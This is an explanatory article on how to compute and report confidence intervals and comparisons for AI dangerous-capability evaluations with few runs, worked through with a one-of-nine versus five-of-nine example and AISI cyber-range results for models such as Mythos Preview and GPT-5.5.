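# Comparing AI models on dual-use code generation when each has only a few attempts

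## What these evaluations count, and why the counts are small

Dual-use code generation means writing software that has both legitimate and harmful uses. Language models now do this, and their developers and several governments test how well they do it.

The most familiar example is a test exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. A security team writes one to prove that a flaw is real and to check that a patch has closed it, but an intruder can use the same program to break in. In biology, laboratories write scripts for robots that pipette liquids, and a script that joins pieces of DNA for routine cloning could also help somebody assemble a dangerous sequence. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had models write such a script for a low-cost commercial robot. Flight software is a third example, since code that steers a small drone by its camera can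 do survey work or guide a weapon. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests in which models write and revise this kind of code for a simulated quadcopter.

Anthropic develops the Claude models and runs its drone tests in-house. Liu and most of the ABC-Bench team work at SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and large AI firms use the benchmark in the model cards they publish with new releases. Private firms such as Irregular test models for hacking ability, as do two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

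AI companies use the results to make decisions about safeguards. OpenAI stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls after preliminary evaluations could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Anthropic cites its own results as grounds for new classifiers, which are filters that block misuse of its models. Evaluators also use results to support claims that one model is more dangerous than another. CAISI (2026), reporting joint tests with AISI, judged Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be "significantly below" the leading models at cyber tasks. The evidence included attacks on a simulated company network, which Kimi K3 completed in one of ten attempts and the two strongest models completed in six and seven of ten.

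### Tasks, runs and success rates

A task is one problem with a fixed definition of success, such as one vulnerability or one simulated network. A run is one fresh attempt by a model at a task, and it ends in success or failure. Often a program judges the result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, ran each generated function against unit tests, which are small automatic checks that the function returns the right output. The number of successes depends a good deal on how much the evaluator requires. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the network's 32 steps, so a more lenient requirement would have turned some of its nine failures into successes.

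The success rate, p, is the probability that a run succeeds. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it as c/n, where c is the number of successes in n runs. The estimate can differ from p because a model's output is partly random, so the same request can produce different programs. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation.

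The usual description of this situation is the binomial model, in which n independent runs share one probability p. The chance of exactly c successes is then

C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c runs out of n. Take a model that succeeds in a third of its runs. In nine runs it will score exactly one success about 12% of the time, and exactly five about 10% of the time. The standard deviation of c/n is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, here about 16 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

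The model needs four assumptions, and real evaluations strain most of them:

- The evaluator fixes n in advance. Somebody who stops at the first success, or adds runs because a result looks odd, has a different experiment.
- Every run ends in success or failure under the same definition.
- Every run has the same p, which requires the same task, model version, tools and token budget (tokens are the word fragments in which developers meter a model's work). In early tests on the simulated network, AISI gave several models 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, and the short runs cannot stand in for long ones. Pooling tasks causes the same trouble. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that one model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.
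- The runs are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the next. Drone launches within a trial fail this test, because the model revises one body of code as it goes.

A fraction should come with a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would contain the true rate, p, in 95% of repeated experiments. If a hundred institutes each made the same nine runs and computed their own interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain p, but no institute could tell whether its own did. The 95% describes the method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that it is commonly misread as the probability that p lies in one particular published range. A Bayesian credible interval does give that probability, but it requires a prior assumption about p.

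Bowyer and colleagues also used simulated data to test the textbook 95% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Even with 100 data points, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model passes or fails every run, the interval has zero width, even though ten attempts cannot establish the rate exactly. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals do not have this fault.

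A confidence interval from repeated runs on a single task doesn't account for the uncertainty from choosing that task. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) separates the effect of which questions a test happens to include from the randomness in a model's answers. More runs on one simulated network reduce only the uncertainty from that randomness, so they give a more precise success rate for that network but not for company networks in general.

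### Three questions put to one fraction

Readers who see a result like one of nine want to know whether the model can do the task at all, how often it succeeds, and whether it succeeds more often than another model.

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task. CAISI concluded from one completed run in ten that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has initial access. Zero successes in ten runs is only weak evidence that a model can't do the task, because a model with a 10% success rate will fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time. This is a problem for safety testing because, as AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out, evaluators may be looking for a single rare success.

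The ratio c/n, reported with its interval, estimates p, the rate at which the model succeeds. This rate matters to anyone who wants to estimate what an attacker would get for a given budget, or to judge whether a laboratory could rely on the model's scripts.

Comparing two models is even harder because both rates are uncertain. If the runs are independent, the variance of the difference between the rates is the sum of their variances. When each estimate has a standard deviation of 16 points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 23. Nine runs can therefore be enough to show that a model is capable of a task but far too few to rank it against another model.

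Reports sometimes present different measures side by side. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 challenges in one suite at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on another. The first result shows how many challenges the model can solve, but gives little information about how reliably it solves them.

### At least one success in k runs

Researchers who test code-writing models have a standard measure for "at least once". It is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If p were known, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. Putting the estimate c/n in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average, because the formula curves: an overestimate of p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. Chen and colleagues therefore use

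pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The fraction on the right is the probability that k different runs, chosen at random from the n recorded, all failed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) still describes this estimator as standard.

If a model succeeds once in nine runs, its pass@1 is 1 − 8/9, or 11%. For pass@5, there are C(9, 5) = 126 ways to pick five of the nine runs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them leave out the success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/126, or 56%. A second model that succeeds in five of nine runs also has a pass@1 of 56%. If one report gives the first model's pass@1 and another gives its pass@5, the two results look as far apart as one success in nine and five in nine, though they describe the same model. Comparing the first model's pass@5 with the second model's pass@1 makes the two models look equal.

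This happens with large samples too. A version of Codex, the early code-writing model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 37.7% of their 164 problems with one sample each, and 77.5% when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 samples passed. But in a small sample, one more success can change the pass@k estimate sharply. In nine runs, zero, one and two successes give pass@5 estimates of 0%, 56% and 83%. Five successes give 100%, because only four runs failed and any five runs must therefore include a success. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and kept k at 100 or below.

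Whether pass@1 or pass@5 is the better measure depends on the user's situation. Pass@5 suits a user who can easily retry and can tell when the code has worked. Pass@1 is more relevant when a failed attempt uses up reagents or an aircraft. A report has to state clearly which it means. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* captions a chart as average success rate "given 5 attempts per task", which most likely means an average over the attempts, but a hurried reader could take it for pass@5.

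### Why the runs are few

Cost only partly explains the small counts. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a simulated network at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs at $85 come to $850, which a government institute can afford. The total rises when evaluators cover many tasks. In the same study, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrower tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That allows 875 million tokens per model for only five runs on each task.

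Evaluators cannot solve the problem of small counts by making runs shorter. AISI has found that fixed token budgets can understate what the newest models can do, so many short runs would give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Longer runs limit how many evaluators can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, uses data from five runs on the simulated network, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens.

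Time limits the number of runs more than money does. On AISI's most difficult network, the median solve took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A hundred such runs, one after another, would cost about $43,000 and take nearly six months. Evaluators can run them in parallel, but each parallel run needs its own copy of the network, and there is little time for testing. AISI tested a pre-release version of the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, over four days in November. CAISI first published its assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model came out, and called the assessment preliminary.

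Some results need human judgement or a physical laboratory. If no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, an expert has to read each output, and Liu and colleagues cite the time this takes as one reason to automate scoring. They tested each model ten times on the robot task in simulation but carried out only three experiments on a real robot, with one model. For each experiment, a person had to prompt the model and load its script, and the DNA then had to be sequenced to confirm that it had assembled correctly. Human comparison groups are small for similar reasons. Qualified biologists spent 175 hours on the benchmark's three tasks and produced nine scored attempts at the robot script.

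Secrecy also keeps the counts small. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is sensible but means that outsiders cannot add their own runs to the official ten, as they can with a public set of programming problems. Habit plays some part too. Ten repeats per task is AISI's default in that report, and Liu and colleagues describe their own ten as consistent with previous work.

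More runs are not always worth the extra computation. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that Perlitz and colleagues cut the computation behind HELM, a broad benchmark of language models, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. AISI's software for ending evaluations early saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs on public benchmarks. Those savings came from tests with more data than they needed. AISI expects smaller savings when the original plan has few unnecessary runs, and a trial of only nine or ten runs has very little to cut.

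## One of nine against five of nine, worked through

Suppose an evaluator gives two models nine runs each at the same task. Model A succeeds once and model B succeeds five times. The example is invented, but many real evaluations are about this size, and it is small enough to check by hand. Assume the four conditions of the binomial model hold, so the observed success rates differ from the true rates only by chance. The observed rates are 11% and 56%, a gap of 44 percentage points.

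### The textbook interval

The textbook interval is also called the Wald interval. With r for the observed rate, c/n, it is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

For model A, r is 0.111 and the standard error is √(0.111 × 0.889/9) = 0.105, so the interval runs from −9.4% to 31.6%, even though a success rate can't be negative. For model B, the standard error is 0.166 and the interval runs from 23.1% to 88.0%, which looks reasonable.

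Cutting model A's interval off at zero, to report 0% to 32%, would leave both ends wrong. The true rate can't be zero, since the model has succeeded once, and the upper end is too low. A model with a true rate of 35% would score one success or none in nine runs about 12% of the time, which is too often to rule out 35%. The formula fails because it computes the standard error as if r were the true rate. When r is low by bad luck, r(1 − r) is low too, so the interval narrows when it should widen.

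With nine runs, one or two successes put the lower end of the interval below zero, and seven or eight put the upper end above 100%. Zero or nine successes give an interval of no width, so only counts from three to six avoid these problems. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called the interval's coverage (how often it contains the true rate) "chaotic" and concluded that the usual textbook advice on when the interval is safe to use cannot be trusted.

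The bootstrap, a popular way to get error bars without a formula, does no better here. It draws thousands of samples of nine, with replacement, from the nine observed results and takes the middle 95% of their averages. For model A, that gives 0% to 33%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated a wide range of evaluation data and found bootstrap intervals too narrow in nearly every case. It strongly advises against using them with fewer than 100 data points.

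### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson

The Wilson interval repairs the Wald formula by computing the standard error at each candidate rate p instead of at r. It contains every p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations:

|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96 they are

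[ r + z²/2n ± z√( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For nine runs, z²/n is 0.427 and z²/(2n) is 0.213. For model A, the centre is (0.111 + 0.213)/1.427 = 0.227 and the half-width is 0.208, so the interval runs from 2.0% to 43.5%. For model B, it runs from 26.7% to 81.1%. The formula pulls the centre away from the observed rate towards one half, which keeps the ends between 0 and 1.

We can check this result by assuming that the true rate is 43.5%. The standard deviation of c/n in nine runs is then √(0.435 × 0.565/9), or 16.5 points, and 1.96 times that is 32.4 points. Subtracting 32.4 points from 43.5% gives the 11.1% that model A scored.

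Wilson's method still approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities themselves. Its lower end is the rate p at which the observed score or a higher one would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper end is the rate at which the observed score or a lower one would have the same probability. Model A's lower end solves 1 − (1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, which gives 0.3%, and its upper end solves (1 − p)⁹ + 9p(1 − p)⁸ = 0.025, which gives 48.2%. Model B's interval is 21.2% to 86.3%.

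Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, but its intervals are wider because success counts are whole numbers and the method always errs toward more coverage. For this reason, Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* also recommends Wilson for small samples, with the Jeffreys interval, which uses a particular Bayesian prior, as the alternative. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across the sample sizes and rates it examined, Wilson's coverage was usually within 2.5 points of the target and fell to 89% at worst, while the extra width of Clopper–Pearson was modest. It leaves the choice to the user but favors the Agresti–Coull interval, a simplified relative of Wilson's. For one success in nine, Agresti–Coull gives −0.2% to 45.7%, so the lower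 limit is again slightly negative.

The Wilson interval covers very low rates poorly, which matters for safety testing. Suppose a model's true success rate is just under 2%. It will succeed at least once in nine runs about 16% of the time, and the Wilson interval will then start at 2.0% or higher, excluding the true rate. Coverage at that rate is therefore only about 83%, compared with about 99% for Clopper–Pearson. An evaluator who saw one success in nine and wanted to know how small the true rate might be should use the Clopper–Pearson lower bound of 0.3%.

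### A Bayesian interval

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution for the success rate before any runs. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n runs, the posterior (the updated distribution) is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + n − c. In effect, the uniform prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data.

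For model A, the posterior is Beta(2, 9), with a mean of 18%. Cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end leaves a 95% credible interval of 2.5% to 44.5%. For model B, the posterior is Beta(6, 5), with a mean of 55% and an interval of 26.2% to 81.3%. These intervals are close to Wilson's, but readers who accept the uniform prior can say that each has a 95% probability of containing the model's true rate.

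The uniform prior is also the obvious thing to object to. An evaluator who has watched ten similar models fail at the task has reason to think a success rate of 80% is less likely than one of 5%, but the uniform prior treats them as equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues reply that a more informative prior gives narrower intervals only if it is roughly right, and that outsiders may see it as arbitrary. They also tested the uniform prior when it was wrong, using simulated models that were nearly all strong or nearly all weak. The Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide, but this problem shrank quickly as data accumulated.

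| 95% interval | Model A, 1 of 9 | Model B, 5 of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −9.4% to 31.6% | 23.1% to 88.0% |
| Wilson | 2.0% to 43.5% | 26.7% to 81.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.3% to 48.2% | 21.2% to 86.3% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.5% to 44.5% | 26.2% to 81.3% |

### Comparing the two models directly

None of these intervals measures the gap between the models. The traditional test for small counts is Fisher's exact test, which gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the two models had the same success rate.

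Fisher's exact test treats the total of six successes in 18 runs as fixed. If the models are equally good, all C(18, 6) = 18,564 ways of placing those successes among the runs are equally likely. Model A gets exactly one success in C(9, 1) × C(9, 5) = 1,134 of them and none in C(9, 6) = 84, so the probability that it does this badly or worse is 1,218/18,564, or 6.6%. An evaluator with no reason to expect model B to win should also count the cases in which model B does this badly or worse, which doubles the probability to a two-sided p-value of 0.13. By the usual convention, which calls a difference significant when p is below 0.05, the difference between the models is not significant after nine runs each.

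The second tool is a confidence interval for the difference. Newcombe's method builds one from the two Wilson intervals. The lower end is the observed difference minus the square root of the sum of two squares: the distance from model B's observed rate down to its lower Wilson limit, and the distance from model A's observed rate up to its upper limit. In percentage points, that is

44.4 − √(28.9² + 32.4²) = 1.0.

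The upper end uses the other two limits:

44.4 + √(25.6² + 9.1²) = 71.6.

The interval runs from about 1 to 72 points and excludes zero. On this evidence the models differ, although the difference was not significant under Fisher's test.

The Bayesian comparison computes the probability that a rate drawn from model B's posterior is higher than one drawn from model A's. With uniform priors, this probability can be calculated exactly and is 97.1%. The same posteriors give a chance of about four in five that the gap exceeds 20 percentage points.

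### Why the answers disagree

Three accepted methods have given p = 0.13, an interval that just excludes zero, and a 97% probability that model B is better. The arithmetic is correct in all three, but the methods make different assumptions, and with only 18 runs those assumptions visibly affect the results.

Fisher's test is conservative because it fixes the total number of successes. With a total of six, model A can have anywhere from none to six, and these seven splits give only four different p-values: 1, 0.62, 0.13 and 0.009. To keep false alarms below 5%, the test can report a difference only when one model has all six successes, so its actual false-alarm rate for this total is 0.9%.

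Some tests are less conservative than Fisher's. The mid-p version of Fisher's test counts splits exactly as extreme as the observed one at half weight, and here it gives p = 0.07. Unconditional tests, such as Barnard's, let the total number of successes vary. Their p-value is the highest probability of a result at least this extreme across all success rates the two models could share. For one of nine against five of nine, it is 0.057, at a shared rate of about a third. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, show similar differences between tests in a medical trial in which 7 of 34 children survived on one dose of a drug and 1 of 34 on another. Fisher's test, which the trial's investigators reported, gave p = 0.054, the mid-p test 0.030 and an unconditional test 0.028. Newcombe's interval for the difference in survival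 ran from 2 to 34 percentage points.

Newcombe's interval errs in the other direction. It uses the same normal approximation as Wilson's, and Fagerland and colleagues found that its coverage can fall somewhat below 95% in small samples. For groups of fewer than 30 observations, they recommend it as a good alternative but prefer the Agresti–Min interval, which inverts an unconditional test and keeps its coverage at 95% or above. Few software packages offered Agresti–Min when they wrote. They also approve a simpler method, Agresti–Caffo, which adds one success and one failure to each model's results before applying the Wald formula. For models A and B it gives −1 to 74 points, which includes zero, while Newcombe's interval excludes zero by one point.

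The Bayesian result depends on the priors. As Bowyer and colleagues note, Altham showed in 1969 that Fisher's p-value is itself the result of a Bayesian analysis with very pessimistic priors, which put all their weight on perfect performance by one model and complete failure by the other. If an evaluator applies these priors against the observed order, with model A presumed perfect and model B certain to fail, the posteriors are Beta(2, 8) for model A and Beta(5, 5) for model B. The probability that model A is better is then 6.6%, exactly the one-sided Fisher figure, compared with 2.9% under uniform priors. Evaluators who find Fisher's implied priors absurd, as many would, have a reason to consider p = 0.13 overcautious. But the 97% probability that model B is better under uniform priors should not be taken for a significant result either. The 95% credible interval for the difference runs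 from about −1 to 70 points, and it includes zero because the 2.9% chance that model A is better exceeds the 2.5% cut off at the lower end.

In this example, the p-value falls above or below 0.05 depending on the method, so an author who had not chosen a method in advance could pick the verdict after seeing the data. The intervals for the difference agree more closely. Newcombe, Agresti–Caffo and the Bayesian calculation all give intervals from around zero to around 70 points, so the data are compatible with anything from nearly equal models to a very large gap. A careful author therefore reports the interval for the difference, names the method, and gives any p-value beside it, as in: "Model B succeeded more often by 44 points (95% Newcombe interval 1 to 72; Fisher's exact test, p = 0.13)."

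### Overlapping intervals

Newcombe's interval for the difference between the two models excludes zero, even though the Wilson intervals it is built from overlap by 17 points. Model A's Wilson interval reaches up to 43.5%, and model B's reaches down to 26.7%. Overlapping error bars, which many readers look for when comparing models, are therefore not enough to conclude that there is no difference.

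Two bars can overlap even when the difference is significant, because errors in independent estimates partly cancel. The bars stay apart only if the gap between the estimates exceeds the sum of their two arms, but the difference is significant if the gap exceeds the square root of the sum of the arms' squares, which is always smaller. With arms of equal length, bars that just touch have a gap of 2 arms, while significance takes only 1.41. For two equal models to produce bars that just touch, model A's estimate would have to be too low and model B's too high at the same time, which happens well under 5% of the time. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, puts the p-value for two just-touching 95% intervals at about 0.006.

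Greenland, Senn, Rothman and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list the overlap rule among the common misreadings of confidence intervals. In their example, the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but the test for a difference gives p = 0.03. They also give two rules that hold when the intervals and the test rest on the same assumptions. If the intervals don't overlap, p is below 0.05. If one interval contains the other's point estimate, p is above 0.05. Neither rule covers Models A and B, because their intervals overlap but neither contains the other's observed rate. Only a direct calculation can settle such a case, and here p is close enough to 0.05 that the results of different direct calculations fall on different sides of it.

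Readers can also be misled into thinking the difference is more certain than it is. AI companies that draw error bars usually draw one standard error in each direction, according to Arawjo, and many do not label them. Even with plenty of data, such a bar has about a 68% chance of containing the true value. It would run from 1% to 22% for model A and from 39% to 72% for model B. Most people who saw the wide gap between the two bars on a chart would take the matter as settled.

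### What ranking adds

So far the comparison has involved two models chosen before anyone saw the results. Rankings are less careful than that.

Suppose two models share a true success rate of one third, which is the rate in the pooled data, six of 18. How often will their scores in nine runs differ by four or more, as the scores of models A and B do? Adding up the binomial probabilities of every such pair of scores gives 7.7%. The answer depends on the shared rate, which nobody knows. At one half it is 9.6%, and at one tenth it is only 0.7%, because both models will usually score zero or one. (Barnard's figure of 5.7% is lower than 7.7% because that test scales each gap by the variation expected at that level. Three against seven counts as less extreme than one against five, although the gap is the same.)

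Suppose five models share the rate of one third and an evaluator ranks them by score. The best and worst models will differ by four or more successes 39% of the time, even though all five are equally good. If a report then presents the top model as five times as successful as the bottom one, or close to that, the difference is due to luck. A large gap is more likely here than with two models because five models form ten pairs, and the ranking picks out the pair with the largest gap. A p-value or interval computed for that pair as if the evaluator had chosen it in advance is too optimistic, and there are standard corrections for this.

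The ranking of models A and B also depends heavily on single runs. If model B had succeeded once more, Fisher's test would have given p = 0.0498, just under the 0.05 threshold. If model A's one successful run had failed, p would have been 0.03. If model B had succeeded once less, p would have been 0.29. One run in 18 can change the verdict from "no evidence" to "significant", and in a real evaluation the outcome of that run might depend on a slow server or a strict definition of success.

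Even small samples usually rank two models correctly when the true difference is large. If the true rates were 11% and 56%, nine runs each would put model B ahead about 97% of the time. But a gap of four also occurs fairly often when there is no true difference, and more often still when it is the largest of ten gaps. Arawjo's statistical software, evalstats, addresses this by sorting models into rank bands, which are groups of models that the data cannot distinguish. It would not band models A and B, because it reports no statistics below 15 data points. Arawjo chose that floor partly because simulations showed that false alarms are hardest to control with so few data points without losing the ability to detect real differences.

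### How far coverage falls in simulation

A worked example can show that the Wald interval fails, but not how often. Bowyer and colleagues measured this by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 data points), making 80,000 sets in total. They computed intervals for every set by several methods and checked whether each interval contained the true rate. They repeated the simulation five times with different random seeds, and the results hardly changed.

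The Wald interval's small shortfall at 100 data points was much larger in smaller samples. In an exact calculation for the same set-up, with true rates spread uniformly, a nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true rate about 77% of the time for ten runs, 75% for nine and 50% for three. With three runs, the four possible scores (none, one, two or three) are equally likely, and scores of none and three give a zero-width interval, which cannot contain the true rate. With nine runs, zero-width intervals account for 20 of the 25 percentage points by which coverage falls short of 100%.

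The bootstrap did badly in the simulations too. The Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage even in small samples, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was too wide. When the simulations compared two independent models, the Wald interval for the difference again fell well short of its nominal coverage. Fisher's test can also give an interval for the odds ratio (the odds of success for one model divided by the odds for the other). This interval kept its guaranteed coverage but was often useless. With ten data points per model, 17% of the intervals were infinitely wide.

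Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model and Bayesian intervals for comparing two. They pass over Newcombe's method because it is harder to implement and missing from standard libraries. But the formula takes one line once the Wilson limits are known, and Fagerland and colleagues found it in several statistical packages in 2011, so that objection is weaker than it looks. The Bayesian method still has independent support. In *Confidence and Credibility Intervals for the Difference of Two Proportions*, Zhang, Gutiérrez Rojas and Cepeda Cuervo compared the two approaches by frequentist criteria and found the best coverage among the Bayesian intervals.

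The simulation's main limitation is that it averages over true rates. A method can do well on average and badly at particular rates, as Wilson does just below 2%. Uniform rates also poorly describe dangerous-capability tests, where many models score near zero. Bowyer and colleagues partly address this with further runs at fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, which gave similar results. By symmetry, the 95% results also apply to a rate of 5%.

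Arawjo simulated true pass rates from 2% to 98% and put more weight on the worst case. The results support the Wilson interval for a single model's pass rate in samples of 10 to 100. Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about paired comparisons, in which both models attempt the same items and the analysis uses the difference on each item. For these comparisons, Arawjo found that an older frequentist interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms than the paired Bayesian method, which also deteriorated beyond about 125 items. This disagreement doesn't affect models A and B, because each model's nine runs are repeats of one task, with no natural pairing between the two sets.

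### The case for standard errors

The Wald interval is still used because it is easy to explain and accurate on benchmarks with thousands of questions. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results closely follows a normal curve, whatever the distribution of the individual results. Standard errors also work for more complex designs. Anthropic recommends using them with paired differences between models. Its advice is based on Miller's formulas, which also cover questions that come in related groups.

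Bowyer and colleagues accept this for large benchmarks. Multiplying the example by a hundred shows why. For 100 successes in 900 runs, Wald gives 9.1% to 13.2% and Wilson gives 9.2% to 13.3%. For 500 in 900, the two agree to a tenth of a percentage point. The disagreement is over what evaluators should do by default. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the better methods are as easy to apply, work as well in large samples and work much better in small ones, so evaluators don't need to decide when a sample is large enough. They decline to name a threshold because it depends on the true rate and on how the questions are related.

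This argument is convincing for a single success rate, because Wilson needs only the same two numbers as Wald. It is weaker for complicated designs, where the Bayesian alternative requires a model of how the questions are related, and a wrong model can also mislead. But in the small-sample simulations, intervals based on standard errors adjusted for related groups also contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level, so there is no easy option for small trials with complicated designs.

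### Which interval to use

- For one model's success rate, use Wilson. Switch to Clopper–Pearson when a decision depends on the end of the interval, or when the count is at or near zero or n.
- Use a Bayesian interval when readers need a probability, and state the prior.
- For two models with separate runs, report Newcombe's interval for the difference. If the report needs a p-value, choose the test before the runs begin.
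- If both models attempted the same items, use a paired method.
- Keep the Wald interval for benchmarks with many hundreds of independent results and rates well away from 0 and 1.

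## Ten or twelve runs on a simulated corporate network

AISI uses simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack without human help. Unlike smaller exercises that test one skill at a time, a range requires a long chain of steps, each depending on the ones before it. AISI has typically made ten or twelve runs per model.

AISI has published most about a range named "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps and ends at a protected database. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI built weaknesses into the network, and nobody defends it.

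### Three, two and six out of ten

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came next, with two of ten, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten, as reported in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model before Mythos Preview, did not complete it in any of its ten attempts.

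| Comparison on The Last Ones | Fisher's p | Difference in points (95% Newcombe interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview 3/10, GPT-5.5 2/10 | 1.00 | 10 (−26 to 44) |
| Newer Mythos 6/10, earlier Mythos 3/10 | 0.37 | 30 (−12 to 60) |
| Newer Mythos 6/10, GPT-5.5 2/10 | 0.17 | 40 (−2 to 67) |
| Mythos Preview 3/10, Opus 4.6 0/10 | 0.21 | 30 (−4 to 60) |

None of these differences is significant, and every interval includes zero. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1 in the top row because five successes can't be divided between two models more evenly than three and two. Every possible result is therefore at least as extreme as the observed one.

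Samples this small can still reveal larger gaps. In the joint test of Kimi K3 mentioned earlier, one success in ten against seven in ten gives p = 0.02, while one in ten against six in ten gives p = 0.057.

GPT-5.5's score is uncertain. In the later post, AISI gives it as three of ten. AISI explains that the new Mythos result comes from a newer checkpoint, but gives no reason for GPT-5.5's extra success. It may have repeated the runs or scored one of them differently. Repeated runs would probably produce a different count, since a model with a true success rate of 25% will get different scores in two sets of ten runs about 79% of the time. With three successes, GPT-5.5 ties with the earlier Mythos Preview, and the p-value for its comparison with the newer one rises from 0.17 to 0.37.

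Press accounts drew firmer conclusions. The Decoder reported the original scores of two and three out of ten under a headline that GPT-5.5 "matches" Claude Mythos. The data establish neither a match nor a difference, since they are compatible with a true lead of 44 percentage points for Mythos Preview or 26 for GPT-5.5. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* (the article on the newer checkpoint) called the later result a breakthrough and noted that the earlier version "had managed just 3 of 10".

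The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, while the earlier version had never succeeded. If the earlier version also had ten attempts, an exact test that combines the two ranges without pooling their runs gives p = 0.07. That is much stronger evidence of improvement than the step from three to six on The Last Ones alone, though it still falls short of the usual threshold.

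AISI's results on narrower tasks also leave it unclear whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview ranks higher. dig.watch reports expert-level pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. All four correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would fit five runs at each of 21 tasks. If that is the design, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by 75 successes to 72. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5, but the set of tasks may have been different.

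### Counting steps instead of completions

A run that fails at step 31 counts the same as one that fails at step 2 if the evaluator records only success or failure. AISI therefore also reports the average number of steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

Partial credit can distinguish between models that never finish and show where they fail. The earlier Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower, so, as AISI points out, its failure there is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled, a difference that a count of completed runs would have missed because both models would have scored zero.

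Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per run, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. This gap is more convincing than the gap between three completions and none, but by less than it seems. Mythos Preview's ten runs covered about 220 steps in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. More than four of the six steps that separate the models therefore come from the three successes that the completion count already includes.

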